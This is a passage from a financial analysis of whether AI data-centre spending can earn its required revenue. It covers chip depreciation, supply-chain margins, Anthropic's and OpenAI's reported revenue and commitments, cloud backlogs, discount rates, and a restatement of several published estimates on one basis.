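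The more a chip earns in its first years, the less its return depends on the later ones. Zeoli considers an H100 bought for $40,000 in the second half of 2023 and rented out at spot prices 70% of the time. After running costs, it earned $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. If it then earns $12,000 a year for three more years, its internal rate of return is about 48% before tax. If the owner had scrapped it after three years, the return would still have been 35%. A chip that cost the same but earned $12,000 every year would return 20% over six years and lose money over three. Early buyers could be wrong about useful life and still profit because they rented out their chips during a severe shortage.

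The claims of fast payback rest on similar prices. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that an AI data centre pays for itself in about a year at on-demand prices from October 2025, with a wide margin of error. Its typical rack holds 72 GPUs and costs about $3 million. Each GPU would have to earn $4.76 an hour after running costs, every hour of the year, to recover that sum in a year, and the building would cost extra. Few owners sell all their hours at on-demand prices. Amazon's estimate of about three years is more cautious, but if its servers lasted only that long, it would recover its money without earning a return.

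Falling rents also change the capital charge. The usual formula assumes that a chip earns the same amount each year. If its income after running costs falls by a fraction g each year, the first year has to bring in more:

First-year charge = K × (r + g) / (1 − ((1 − g) / (1 + r))^n)

If g is 18%, the annual rate at which A100 rents have fallen, $100 of chips with a five-year life must earn $36 in the first year and about $16 in the last to return 10%. The level charge, which assumes equal earnings every year, is $26. Lengthening the life from five years to seven cuts the first-year charge by 12%, to $32, but cuts the level charge by 22%. Extra years at the end of a chip's life are worth less than the standard formula implies, because the chip earns little in them.

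### Why a short life raises required revenue twice

A chip with a shorter life must repay its cost faster. To earn a 10% return on $100 of chips, the owner must charge $40 a year if the chips last three years and $23 a year if they last six. The owner of three-year chips must also replace them to keep offering the same amount of computing. Over six years, customers would pay $241 for two sets of three-year chips, compared with $138 for one set of six-year chips. If computing had become cheaper and the second set cost half as much, the total for the two sets would be $181.

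In Goldman's baseline for the whole industry, all the equipment bought from 2026 onwards is still in use in 2031 if it lasts six years. If it lasts only three, everything bought before 2029 is out of use by then, and replacing it would cost almost $2 trillion at the original prices. The table gives the capital charge for 2031 at a 10% return, excluding running costs and the AI companies' margin.

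| Case | Cost of equipment in use in 2031 | Capital charge in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Six-year life | $5.1 trillion | $1.17 trillion |
| Three-year life, no extra purchases | $3.1 trillion | $1.26 trillion |
| Three-year life, replacements at half price | $4.1 trillion | $1.65 trillion |
| Three-year life, replacements at original price | $5.1 trillion | $2.05 trillion |

If the companies buy no extra equipment, the charge barely rises, but they have almost 40% less equipment to earn the money to cover it. Replacing the lost capacity adds another $0.4–0.8 trillion a year. Shortening the useful life without changing the capex forecast, as in Goldman's table, accounts for the faster repayment but omits the replacement purchases.

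Half-price replacements are only a limited help to owners, because competitors can buy them too. Rajgopal points out that rivals with newer, cheaper computing can undercut a company that still has to recover the cost of older equipment. The owner of the six-year chips may then be unable to collect $23 a year in their last three years.

New chips may not fit into the old buildings either. Amazon says its data centre buildings last more than 30 years and can house five or six generations of servers, as 张 reports. Goldman is less confident, because the power needed for a rack of GPUs has risen from about 40 kilowatts in Nvidia's Hopper generation to 130–200 in Blackwell, and future designs need more than 500. It says some data centres designed less than two years ago may already lack the power and cooling for the next chips. In Goldman's baseline, replacing the building as well would cost an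 owner another $15 billion per gigawatt.

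## Margins along the supply chain and the revenue earned so far

Whatever a data centre's owner has to charge, end customers pay more, because the companies in between keep part of every sale.

Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI coding tool. The company that makes the tool has no model of its own, so it pays $70 to a model developer such as Anthropic. The developer pays $50 of that to a cloud provider for computing. At the proportions in the opening $100 billion example, the provider needs about $35 of the $50 to recover the cost of its equipment and buildings. If the provider spends half of that on Nvidia's chips, as Cahn assumes, Nvidia receives $17.60. The table shows the rounded amounts in dollars.

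| Company | Receives | Pays to suppliers | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | 100 | 70 for the model | 30 |
| Model developer | 70 | 50 for computing | 20 |
| Cloud provider | 50 | 17.60 for Nvidia chips, 17.60 for other equipment and buildings, 3.50 for running costs | 11.20 |
| Nvidia | 17.60 | 4.40 to make the chips | 13.20 |

The first two companies have to pay their staff out of what they keep, and Nvidia has to pay its chip designers. Nvidia reported an operating profit of 67% of revenue for its latest quarter. At that rate it would keep about $11.80 of the $17.60 before tax, slightly more than the cloud provider earns on all its invested capital.

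The application company and the model developer each keep about 30% of what they receive, so only about half of the customer's money reaches the data centre. A customer who buys directly from the model developer avoids one of those margins. The next table shows how much end customers would have to pay, in billions of dollars a year, depending on what share of their money is spent on computing. The first two amounts use the example's 10% return and five-year life, and the last uses Goldman's target of $474 billion a year for six companies.

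| Share spent on computing | $100 billion of capex | $1 trillion of AI investment | Goldman's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95 | 946 | 1,580 |
| 50% | 57 | 568 | 949 |
| 70% | 41 | 405 | 678 |

Anthropic's accounts show how hard it is to pick one of these rows. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. It spent $2.4 billion (15% of revenue) on serving customers and $9.7 billion (60%) on computing and infrastructure for research and new models. Anthropic also says it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. Its revenue was only $1.35 for every dollar of these two expenses combined, so the company must be using a narrower definition or a different period.

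The share used to calculate required revenue should include research, because data centre owners also have to recover the cost of chips used for training. (Morgan Stanley's 46% return on selling model access seems to leave out this cost.) But 74% is the share for a company that is still investing heavily, and it leaves little for salaries and profit.

OpenAI may have spent more than 100% of its revenue on computing. It had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, and it paid close to half of those costs to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Some of the money paid to Microsoft may have been for other things. A company can spend more on computing than it earns only while investors make up the difference, so spending a very high share of revenue on computing doesn't mean that customers need to pay less in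 the long run.

### What cheaper chips would change

Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so a chip that costs $10,000 to make sells for $40,000. If competition cut the margin to 50%, the same chip would sell for $20,000. In the $100 billion example, where half the money goes to Nvidia, the same data centre would then cost $75 billion. Required provider revenue would fall from $28.4 billion to $21.8 billion a year, and required end-customer revenue from $57 billion to $44 billion. Nvidia's market position therefore accounts for a large part of required revenue.

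Nvidia's margin was 74.8% in the latest quarter, and secwatch.observer reports that the company expects 71–72% in the next. That drop would mean either that prices fall about 12% while chips cost the same to make, or that chips cost about 13% more to make while prices stay the same, which would save data centre owners nothing. Higher costs seem the likelier reason, given the jump in memory prices that Cahn describes.

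Lower chip prices also might not reduce total spending. Goldman Sachs distinguishes buyers who need a fixed amount of computing, and would spend less, from buyers who would use the savings to train larger models and serve more people. Its baseline is closer to the second case, in which cheaper chips mostly move profit from Nvidia to the hyperscalers and their customers. The industry would still have to earn a return on roughly the same capital, but it would have more computing to sell, which makes the required revenue easier to reach.

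### Double counting

In the coding-tool example, the application company reports $100 of revenue, the model developer $70, the cloud provider $50 and Nvidia $17.60. These add up to almost $238, but the customer paid only $100. Adding Anthropic's subscription revenue to the cloud revenue Amazon earns from Anthropic also counts some of the same money twice. End-customer revenue can be compared with an end-customer requirement such as Cahn's, and cloud revenue with a provider requirement such as Goldman's $1.42 trillion, but the two can't be added.

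Estimates of the "AI market" are especially easy to misuse. In September 2025, the research firm Gartner expected the market to exceed $2 trillion in 2026. CIO Dive reported that applications, infrastructure software and services made up only about a third of that. Most of the rest is presumably hardware, which AI revenue has to pay for.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures aren't fully comparable. Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). If a customer pays $100 for a model through a partner that keeps $20, the first method gives $100 and the second gives $80. Adding the two companies' revenue together therefore misses some of what OpenAI's end customers pay.

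### Revenue paid for by suppliers

Amazon and Alphabet both own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing. Suppose Amazon buys $10 billion of new Anthropic shares and Anthropic spends the money renting Amazon's servers. Amazon then records $10 billion of cloud revenue, although no end customer has paid anything and Amazon's cash has fallen by the cost of running the servers. In effect, Amazon has bought the shares with server time. That can be a good investment, but the shares will keep their value only if Anthropic's customers eventually pay enough.

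Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, points out that outsiders can't tell how much of the cloud demand would exist without these investments. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file before selling shares to the public, Anthropic describes the holders of one class of non-voting shares as mainly strategic business partners. The stakes also directly affect the suppliers' profits. Amazon's second-quarter income included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from its stake in Anthropic. That gain is not AI revenue and shouldn't count towards the revenue requirement.

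Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so customers covered about 97% of its operating costs. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, so its customers covered less than half. Cloud revenue from OpenAI therefore depends much more on investors than cloud revenue from Anthropic does, whether or not those investors are also OpenAI's suppliers.

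### Gains that don't appear as AI sales

Some AI spending pays off without producing any revenue labeled as AI. Suppose Meta spends $10 billion a year on computing to choose advertisements better, and its advertising sales rise by $12 billion with little other cost. Meta has recovered the cost of the computing, but its accounts record the extra sales as advertising revenue. 张 reports that Goldman considers advertising at Meta, Alphabet and Amazon the most mature way of earning money from consumer AI.

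A company that saves $1 billion in wages by using its own servers to answer customers' questions can also put the whole $1 billion towards the capital charge and running costs, because no application company or model developer takes a margin. If AI companies spend half their revenue on computing, it would take $2 billion of AI sales to bring the data centre's owner the same amount.

These gains could be large, but outsiders can rarely measure them, because Meta's advertising sales would probably have grown without AI. An analyst who leaves advertising gains out of AI revenue should also leave the servers that produce them out of capex. At the example's proportions, Meta's expected capex of about $140 billion in 2026 would require about $40 billion a year in provider revenue, if it all went on AI. If Meta used all the equipment itself, the whole amount would have to come from better advertising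 and lower costs.

### What AI companies earn now

The most complete figures are for the two largest model developers. The table gives them in billions of dollars. OpenAI's nine-month figure is an estimate based on second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, up 18% from the first quarter.

| Company | Revenue, January–September 2026 | Third quarter | Third quarter × 4 | Latest run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
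| Anthropic | 33.2 | 17.0 | 68 | 81 |
| OpenAI | about 22 | 10.0 | 40 | about 50 |
| Both | about 56 | 27.0 | 108 | about 131 |

The same two companies can therefore be said to have $56 billion or $131 billion of revenue. A run rate is recent revenue converted to an annual figure. Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the last 28 days by 13, and monthly subscription fees by 12. Its run rate was $81 billion at the end of October, about $10 billion more than a month earlier by Ehsan's calculation, but it had recorded only $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic cautions that the run rate is not a forecast and that outsiders haven't verified it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

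A run rate is a reasonable measure of current sales when a company is growing quickly, since revenue for the whole year will include months when it was much smaller. It becomes misleading if people assume the growth will continue. OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50% from the second quarter to the third, but its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) adds that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's own projections. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and the company warns that growth could slow sharply.

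Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. 孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, reports that it had reached a pace of $1 billion a year by the end of August. The company now earns about half its revenue from businesses and half from consumers.

The hyperscalers' AI revenue is much harder to estimate. Amazon's AWS had revenue of $46 billion in the third quarter, 39% more than a year earlier, which is an increase of about $52 billion at an annual rate. Some of that increase is unrelated to AI, and some is money that Anthropic had already collected from its own customers. Amazon doesn't disclose how much Anthropic pays it. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled, and the same questions apply to that increase.

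Gartner estimates how much customers pay to rent AI computing, but its definition is narrow. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast worldwide spending on "AI-optimized infrastructure as a service" of $42 billion in 2026 and $66 billion in 2027. Anthropic alone has about $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year from October 2026, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure. Gartner must therefore be leaving out many of the large contracts and leases between AI companies and their suppliers.

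At the third quarter's pace, end-customer revenue is at least $108 billion a year. That figure excludes AI products that Google and Microsoft sell themselves, businesses that rent computing for their own models, and Chinese companies. If these together brought in as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, the total would be about $216 billion.

Today's customers are using equipment bought mostly in earlier years, so the fairest comparison is with the $633 billion that Goldman's six companies spent on AI computing from 2023 to 2025. Under the example's assumptions, that equipment requires about $359 billion a year in revenue from end customers. The two model developers' revenue is 30% of this, and the more generous total is about 60%. Advertising gains and internal savings would fill part of the gap, and some of the equipment may have been in use for less than a year.

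Elliott (2026), in *The Shit Returns Coming on All This AI Capex*, uses a weaker test, which is whether AI revenue exceeds depreciation. He wrote in June that it finally did, but called this a very low bar. He thinks a decent return on all the planned capex would require revenue to grow over the next five years even faster than its recent 100% a year.

### Compared with the guesses of 2023 and 2024

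OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn more than Cahn assumed the whole industry would earn in either of his first two estimates. He assumed $71 billion a year in 2023 and about $73 billion in 2024, and nearly all of it came from placeholder figures for large technology companies. Anthropic, which wasn't on his list, now brings in 63% of the two companies' combined revenue.

Spending has grown as well, so whether the industry is closer to earning the required revenue depends on whether the placeholders in the 2024 count are included. With them, AI revenue in 2024 was about 12% of Cahn's $600 billion requirement, while the two companies' $108 billion is only about 6% of the $1.7 trillion that his method gives for Nvidia's latest quarter. Without them, the 2024 count includes only OpenAI's reported $3.4 billion, or 0.6% of the requirement, and the share has risen about tenfold in two years.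 These percentages divide one year's sales by a lifetime requirement, so they are useful only for comparing one year with another.

### The cloud backlog

Cloud companies often answer doubts about demand by citing their backlog, the value of signed contracts for services they haven't yet delivered. AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud had a combined backlog of about $1.69 trillion in mid-2026, up 152% in a year. According to 张, Goldman calculated that the three companies need $1.00 trillion of revenue from 2028 to 2030 to earn its 15% return on their 2026 and 2027 capex. That is 59% of their existing backlog, before any new contracts.

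The comparison is less favourable than it looks because the backlog also covers other years. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, but expects to incur only about half, $451.6 billion, before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. If the cloud providers' contracts had the same timing, about $845 billion of their backlog would become revenue by the end of 2030, some of it before 2028. The true amount may be higher because ordinary cloud contracts are probably shorter than Anthropic's leases. Part of the backlog is also for services other than AI, and the providers will deliver some of the backlog from data centres built before 2026 or after 2027.

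Some of Anthropic's contracts require it to make minimum purchases, or to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. A cloud company with such a contract gets paid even if demand for AI falls, as long as the customer has the money.

A few customers account for a large share of these commitments. Kahn reports that Anthropic had pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business. If all of that were in the three clouds' backlog, it would make up 23% of the total. SpaceX's part doesn't belong there, but leases could add to the figure. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* that leases with Google and the chip designer Broadcom made up nearly a third of Anthropic's commitments, which then stood at $895.4 billion. OpenAI's contracts increase the concentration further. Goldman's comparison would still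 hold without Anthropic's $389.9 billion, since $1.3 trillion would be left, but not if more than $690 billion were lost.

Whether Anthropic can pay its commitments depends on how fast it grows. The $70.7 billion due in the year from October 2026 is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's pace. From then until the end of 2030, its commitments average about $117 billion a year. If it spent half its revenue on computing, it would need revenue of $234 billion a year, about 3.5 times the third quarter's pace. At that quarter's growth rate, Anthropic would reach that level in less than a year. With no further growth, it couldn't pay without raising a lot of money. A share sale in the price range it set in November would raise up to $64.4 billion, less than one year's commitments.

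Anthropic's own customers have committed to relatively little future spending. Its backlog was about $10.8 billion at the end of June. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from business customers who pay for what they use, and many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. The company has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending. For now, the cloud companies' backlog from Anthropic depends mostly on customers who haven't made such commitments.

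OpenAI looks less able to pay from its own sales. Its loss is larger than its revenue, and it was recently seeking no more than $20 billion in new capital. Not counting its existing cash, that would cover less than two quarters of losses at the third quarter's rate. If either company ran short of cash, its suppliers could renegotiate or rent the capacity to someone else, though probably in a weak market.

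### Gartner's forecast

In October, Gartner (2026) estimated that AI data centre owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced capex, financing costs and a 12% return on invested capital (ROIC). It expects enterprise and consumer AI revenue attributable to those data centres to reach no more than $3.6 trillion, according to *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* (Cooter, 2026). That leaves a shortfall of $4.9 trillion. The capex is nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030, according to *More than $3.5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending at risk by 2030* (Dhruvaraj, 2026).

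Gartner's shortfall comes largely from its deadline rather than from pessimism about sales. The $3.6 trillion it expects over five years averages $720 billion a year, almost seven times what OpenAI and Anthropic now bring in. The $8.5 trillion of required revenue exceeds the $7 trillion of capex, so Gartner seems to require owners to recover all their capex by the end of 2030, including the cost of equipment bought that year. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) omits the deadline from its headline, even though much of this equipment would still have years of earning ahead of it by then.

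A capital charge gives a much smaller requirement. Suppose the companies spend $1 trillion in 2026 and $1.5 trillion in each of the next four years, and each year's purchases last five years and start earning the year after they are bought. At a 12% discount rate and the example's running costs, owners would need about $3.9 trillion of provider revenue by the end of 2030. That is close to the $3.6 trillion Gartner expects, though owners would need several trillion dollars more after 2030 to recover the rest of their investment.

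It is also unclear whether the forecast $3.6 trillion is what data centre owners receive or what end customers pay. If owners receive it, they would nearly meet this lower requirement. If end customers pay it and AI companies spend half of it on computing, owners would receive only $1.8 trillion, leaving a shortfall of about $2.1 trillion. The $3.6 trillion may also include revenue from equipment bought before 2026, which would make the shortfall larger.

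Gartner says that over $3.5 trillion of the spending, about half the total, could be exposed to write-downs by the end of 2030 if AI providers keep spending at their current pace. It thinks the hyperscalers are large enough to absorb the pressure, but expects more than 80% of neoclouds, the smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to stop operating independently. Will Sommer, the Gartner analyst behind the forecast, also says too many companies are trying to supply every layer of AI themselves, and that not all of them can succeed at it (Dina, 2026, *AI infrastructure spending*).

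## Discount rates, timing and the estimates on one basis

The required returns in the published estimates range from zero in Cahn's rule to 15% in Sheridan's, and analysts rarely explain how they chose them. Analysts also treat time differently, which affects the answer more than it first appears to.

### What a required return should reflect

Investors compare an investment with what they could earn elsewhere at the same risk. Lenders collect before shareholders do, so they accept a lower return. The cost of capital is the average of the two rates, weighted by how much money each group provides. In NYU Stern's *Cost of Equity and Capital (US)* (2026), shareholders of American computer services companies require 8.8%, and borrowing costs the companies about 4% after tax relief on interest. Shareholders provide 80% of the money, so the cost of capital is 7.8%.

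The finance professor Aswath Damodaran, who compiles those figures, argues in *Data Update 5 for 2026* (Damodaran, 2026) that the discount rate should reflect the risk of the investment, not of the company making it. Suppose Microsoft builds a data centre for an AI startup. Microsoft can borrow cheaply because businesses everywhere pay for its software, but the data centre's income depends on the startup. If Microsoft tested the project against its own borrowing cost, its shareholders would take on the startup's risk without extra return.

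Loans to CoreWeave, the largest of the specialist AI clouds whose loans are public, show how much borrowing rates depend on the project. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) compares three of them. An $8.5 billion loan in March, backed by strong customer contracts, cost 2.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate. Loans in May and August cost 4.5 and 5.5 points above it. The August loan lasts about five years but the customer contracts behind it average three, so lenders bear the risk that the chips will not be rented in the last two. CoreWeave (2026) described their willingness to lend beyond the contracts as a sign of confidence in the long-term value of GPUs, though they charged a higher rate for the risk.

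A high target return can also be a rough allowance for bad outcomes. Suppose investors want 10% on $100 of five-year chips, and there is a one-in-five chance that the chips earn only half of what the owner plans. The owner then has to plan for $29.30 a year to earn an average of $26.40, the amount that gives a 10% return. If the plan is met, the return is about 14%, though investors expect only 10%. Sheridan's 15% may include such an allowance. An analyst who has already lowered the sales forecast to allow for bad outcomes would count them twice by also raising the discount rate for them.

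### Current rates

| Investment | Yearly rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Property trusts | 5.3% | Cost of capital |
| Computer services | 7.8% | Cost of capital |
| System and application software | 9.3% | Cost of capital |
| Internet software | 10.7% | Cost of capital |
| Small, newly listed AI company | 11.7% | Damodaran's starting point for cost of capital |
| CoreWeave loan backed by contracts, November | 7–7.5% | Expected cost of debt |
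| CoreWeave unsecured bonds, mid-October | about 15% | Market yield on debt |

Damodaran's data has no separate row for hyperscalers, but their businesses resemble those in the software and computer services rows, which suggests a discount rate of 8–11%. Other assumptions give somewhat higher rates. Damodaran's figures imply that investors want about 4.5 percentage points more from an average share than from a safe bond. Kroll (2026), a valuation firm, recommends 5 points, which would raise the internet software rate to about 11.5%. PwC (2026) puts the cost of capital for technology companies at 10.2–12.1%. The 10% used in the earlier examples is therefore reasonable for a hyperscaler.

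Evalueserve (2026) argues that the hyperscalers' true cost of capital is higher than the usual figures because their leases and purchase commitments act like debt. These commitments do make the shares riskier, but the effect on the average cost of capital is probably smaller, since counting them as debt also gives more weight to debt, which is cheaper than equity.

No single discount rate suits all specialist clouds. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) reports that CoreWeave's bonds yielded 9.675% when the company sold them in June and about 15% one week in October. Risky corporate bonds yielded 8.41% on average that week, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). Bondholders earn the 15% if CoreWeave pays in full. If they expect to lose 4% of their money a year to defaults,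 they expect to earn about 11%.

CoreWeave pays much less interest than the bond yield suggests. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, puts its interest costs at $846 million for the third quarter, or about 8% a year on CoreWeave's average debt. Those costs were still 23% of its revenue and four times its operating income.

Lenders now cover more than 85% of the cost of a typical data centre, according to JPMorgan figures in Fortune (2026). If lenders charged 7.25% and owners required a 20% return on the other 15%, the project would have to return about 9%. A specialist cloud with long contracts from financially strong customers could therefore have about the same cost of capital as a hyperscaler. A specialist cloud that buys chips without such contracts might need a return of 15% or more.

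Discount rates are hardest to choose for model developers. Damodaran would value a small, newly listed AI company with global operations at a cost of capital of 11.66%, falling towards 8.65% as it matures. Anthropic is large, but its prospects are extremely uncertain. 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026) reports that Damodaran expects Anthropic's yearly revenue to reach about $1 trillion by 2036, with a best case of $1.5 trillion and a worst case of $200 billion. This wide range doesn't by itself justify a discount rate of 20% or 30%, because investors who own shares in many companies can spread the risk that one company loses to its rivals, and they demand extra return mainly for risks that affect the whole market.

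### How much the rate changes the answer

The table shows the yearly capital charge on $100 of equipment that lasts five years. The last column adds $2 of running costs and assumes that half of what end customers pay goes to computing.

| Required return | Capital charge | End-customer revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20 | $44 |
| 5% | $23 | $50 |
| 10% | $26 | $57 |
| 15% | $30 | $64 |
| 25% | $37 | $78 |

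Raising the discount rate from 5% to 15%, a range that covers most of the rates above, increases required revenue by 27%. Assuming that chips last three years instead of six increases it by 69%. If AI companies spend 30% of their revenue on computing instead of 70%, required revenue more than doubles. Arguing about the discount rate will therefore seldom settle disagreements about whether AI spending can pay off.

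The rate matters much more for buildings. Over 20 years, the yearly charge on $100 doubles from $8 at a 5% return to $16 at 15%, because the owner waits so long to get the money back.

Tax raises the required charge slightly. The cost-of-capital figures above are after-tax rates, while the simple charge of $26.40 provides a 10% return before tax. With a 21% tax rate and equal yearly depreciation, the owner needs $28.10 to earn 10% after tax.

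### Delays and slow starts

The cost of a delay between paying for equipment and using it depends on whether the chips lose value before they are used. Suppose a company spends $100 billion and the equipment starts work one or two years late. If the chips then earn money for a full five years, the only extra cost is the return owed to investors for the delay. But if better chips make them uneconomic five years after purchase, regardless of when they started work, the company also loses one or two years of earnings. The table gives yearly amounts in billions of dollars at a 10% return.

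| Delay | Capital charge, full five years of use | End-customer revenue | Capital charge, use ends five years after purchase | End-customer revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 57 | 26.4 | 57 |
| One year | 29.0 | 62 | 34.7 | 73 |
| Two years | 31.9 | 68 | 48.7 | 101 |

A two-year delay raises required revenue by 19% in the first case and by 78% in the second. Chips that sit in a warehouse because the building has no power therefore raise it much more than a late building with no chips yet. Owners can limit the increase by buying the chips last. If only the $35 billion for buildings is spent a year early, the capital charge rises to only $27.3 billion.

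Sales can also start slowly. If the data centre opens on time but customers use only half its capacity in the first year and three-quarters in the second, end-customer revenue has to reach $69 billion a year once the data centre is full. That is slightly more than it would need if it opened two years late with chips that kept their value.

Some AI cloud companies now ask customers to pay in advance. CoreWeave expects about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over three months, Dina reports. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes customers as a second source of finance alongside lenders. Such a deal can make sense for both sides. If a customer's money costs 10% a year and the cloud company's costs 15%, paying $100 a year early costs the customer $10 and saves the cloud company $15. The customer still has to earn that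 $10 from its own sales.

### Why fast growth makes revenue look low

Revenue lags behind spending, so when capex grows fast, revenue looks small relative to it even if every project pays off. The next table shows the size of this effect, assuming that each year's equipment starts earning the year after purchase and returns exactly 10%, and that capex has grown at a constant rate for years.

| Yearly growth of capex | End-customer revenue needed, as a share of this year's capex |
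|---|---|
| 0% | 284% |
| 25% | 153% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 75% | 71% |
| 100% | 55% |

Hyperscaler capex grew 73% in 2025 and 87% in 2026, so revenue equal to about 70% of current spending would be enough for now. End-customer AI revenue is $108–216 billion a year, only 11–22% of the roughly $1 trillion of AI investment in 2026. Growth therefore explains much of the apparent gap, and late openings, advertising gains and internal savings would have to account for the rest.

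The table also shows that if capex had been growing by 75% a year and then stayed level, required revenue would quadruple over the next five years, from 71% of capex to 284%. An industry can therefore look healthy during the boom, before it is clear whether customers will pay enough.

Shipp and Beale (2026), in *What Does Hyperscaler Capex Have to Earn?*, trace this path in LPL Financial's model of an average hyperscaler's cloud division. On consensus forecasts, the division's capex is 104% of its revenue in 2026, yet its return on invested capital (ROIC) never falls below 13.9%. They also model a more efficient version and two in which demand is weaker than expected.

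| Case | Revenue growth per year, 2025–2030 | Capex as a share of revenue, 2030 | ROIC, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus demand, better efficiency | 34% | 36% | 22.9% |
| Consensus | 34% | 51% | 17.1% |
| Weaker demand, spending cut back | 22% | 48% | 8.7% |
| Weaker demand, costs already committed | 18% | over 80% | 4.7% |

In the third case, which Shipp and Beale consider realistic, revenue grows to 2.7 times its 2025 level, but the return is around or below the cost of capital because the division built capacity for customers who arrived late or not at all. The model covers whole cloud divisions, whose older, more profitable services raise the average return, so returns on the AI equipment alone could be lower.

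S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that investment booms typically turn when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. CoreWeave has reached that point with unsecured debt at the parent company, and doesn't plan to sell any more of it at current yields through 2027. It still expects capex of at least $37 billion in 2026, so it is still building but looking for cheaper financing.

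### The estimates as multiples of capex

With level spending, lifetime and yearly requirements are the same number, so each estimate becomes a multiple of yearly capex, whatever period it covers:

- Bain: $2 trillion / $500 billion = 4
- Cahn: $1.5 trillion / $750 billion = 2
- Sheridan at Goldman Sachs: $474 billion × 5 years / $1,726 billion = 1.4
- JPMorgan: $650 billion / about $1 trillion = 0.65

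JPMorgan's multiple fits least closely because it uses the average yearly spending in the bank's five-year model, while the $650 billion in required revenue would have to continue forever.

| Estimate | Multiple | Whose revenue | Required return | Useful life | AI companies' margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bain | 4 | Provider | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Cahn | 2 | End customer | Zero, implied | Absent | 50%, shared with the hyperscaler |
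| Sheridan | 1.4 | Provider | 15% stated, 7.5% on the full outlay | Five years for equipment, 15 for buildings | Absent |
| JPMorgan | 0.65 | Unclear, closer to investors' profit | 10%, stated | Endless, implied | Absent |

Bain's multiple is six times JPMorgan's, mainly because the required revenue covers different things in each. The next table breaks down the revenue each method requires per $100 of capex. The first column assumes a 10% return, a five-year life and half of end-customer revenue spent on computing, as in the $100 billion example.

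| What the revenue pays for | $100 billion example | Bain | Cahn | Sheridan | JPMorgan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the equipment and buildings | $100 | $100 | $100 | $80 | – |
| Investors' return, including any tax | $32 | – | – | $47 | $65 |
| Running costs | $10 | – | – | $10 | – |
| AI companies' other costs and profit | $142 | – | – | – | – |
| Everything else, not broken down | – | $300 | $100 | – | – |
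| Total | $284 | $400 | $200 | $137 | $65 |

Sheridan's first entry is below $100 because the buildings keep some of their value after five years. JPMorgan's revenue figure apparently covers only the investors' return, while Bain's has to support a whole cloud company. The required return explains little of the spread between the estimates, because raising it from zero to 15% in the example increases the multiple only from 2.2 to 3.2.

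Under the example's assumptions, the four estimates differ only in how much capex they assume. If capex stays at $1 trillion a year, providers need $1.42 trillion in yearly revenue and end customers have to pay $2.84 trillion a year. The last table keeps each estimate's own yearly capex and replaces its other assumptions with the example's, with figures in billions of dollars a year.

| Estimate | Yearly capex | Revenue at the original multiple | Restated provider revenue | Restated end-customer revenue |
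|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bain, 2025 | 500 | 2,000 | 710 | 1,420 |
| Cahn, July 2026 | 750 | 1,500 | 1,060 | 2,130 |
| Sheridan, September 2026 | 863 | 1,190 | 1,220 | 2,450 |
| JPMorgan, November 2025 | about 1,000 | 650 | 1,420 | 2,840 |

Putting the estimates on one basis reverses their order. Bain's goes from highest to lowest because Bain assumed the least spending, while JPMorgan's $650 billion, which seemed the easiest to reach, becomes the largest requirement. Sheridan's estimate barely changes at the provider level, because a 15% return on half the outlay comes to about as much as a 10% discount rate on all of it. It doubles only when AI companies have to resell the computing.

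These totals apply to a year in which spending has been level for five years. The roughly $1 trillion invested in 2026 alone requires $568 billion a year from end customers. That falls to $310 billion if the return is 5%, the equipment lasts six years and 70% of revenue is spent on computing. It rises to $1.5 trillion if the return is 15%, the equipment lasts three years and 30% of revenue is spent on computing, though that revenue is then needed for only three years.

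## From required revenue to customers, prices and tasks

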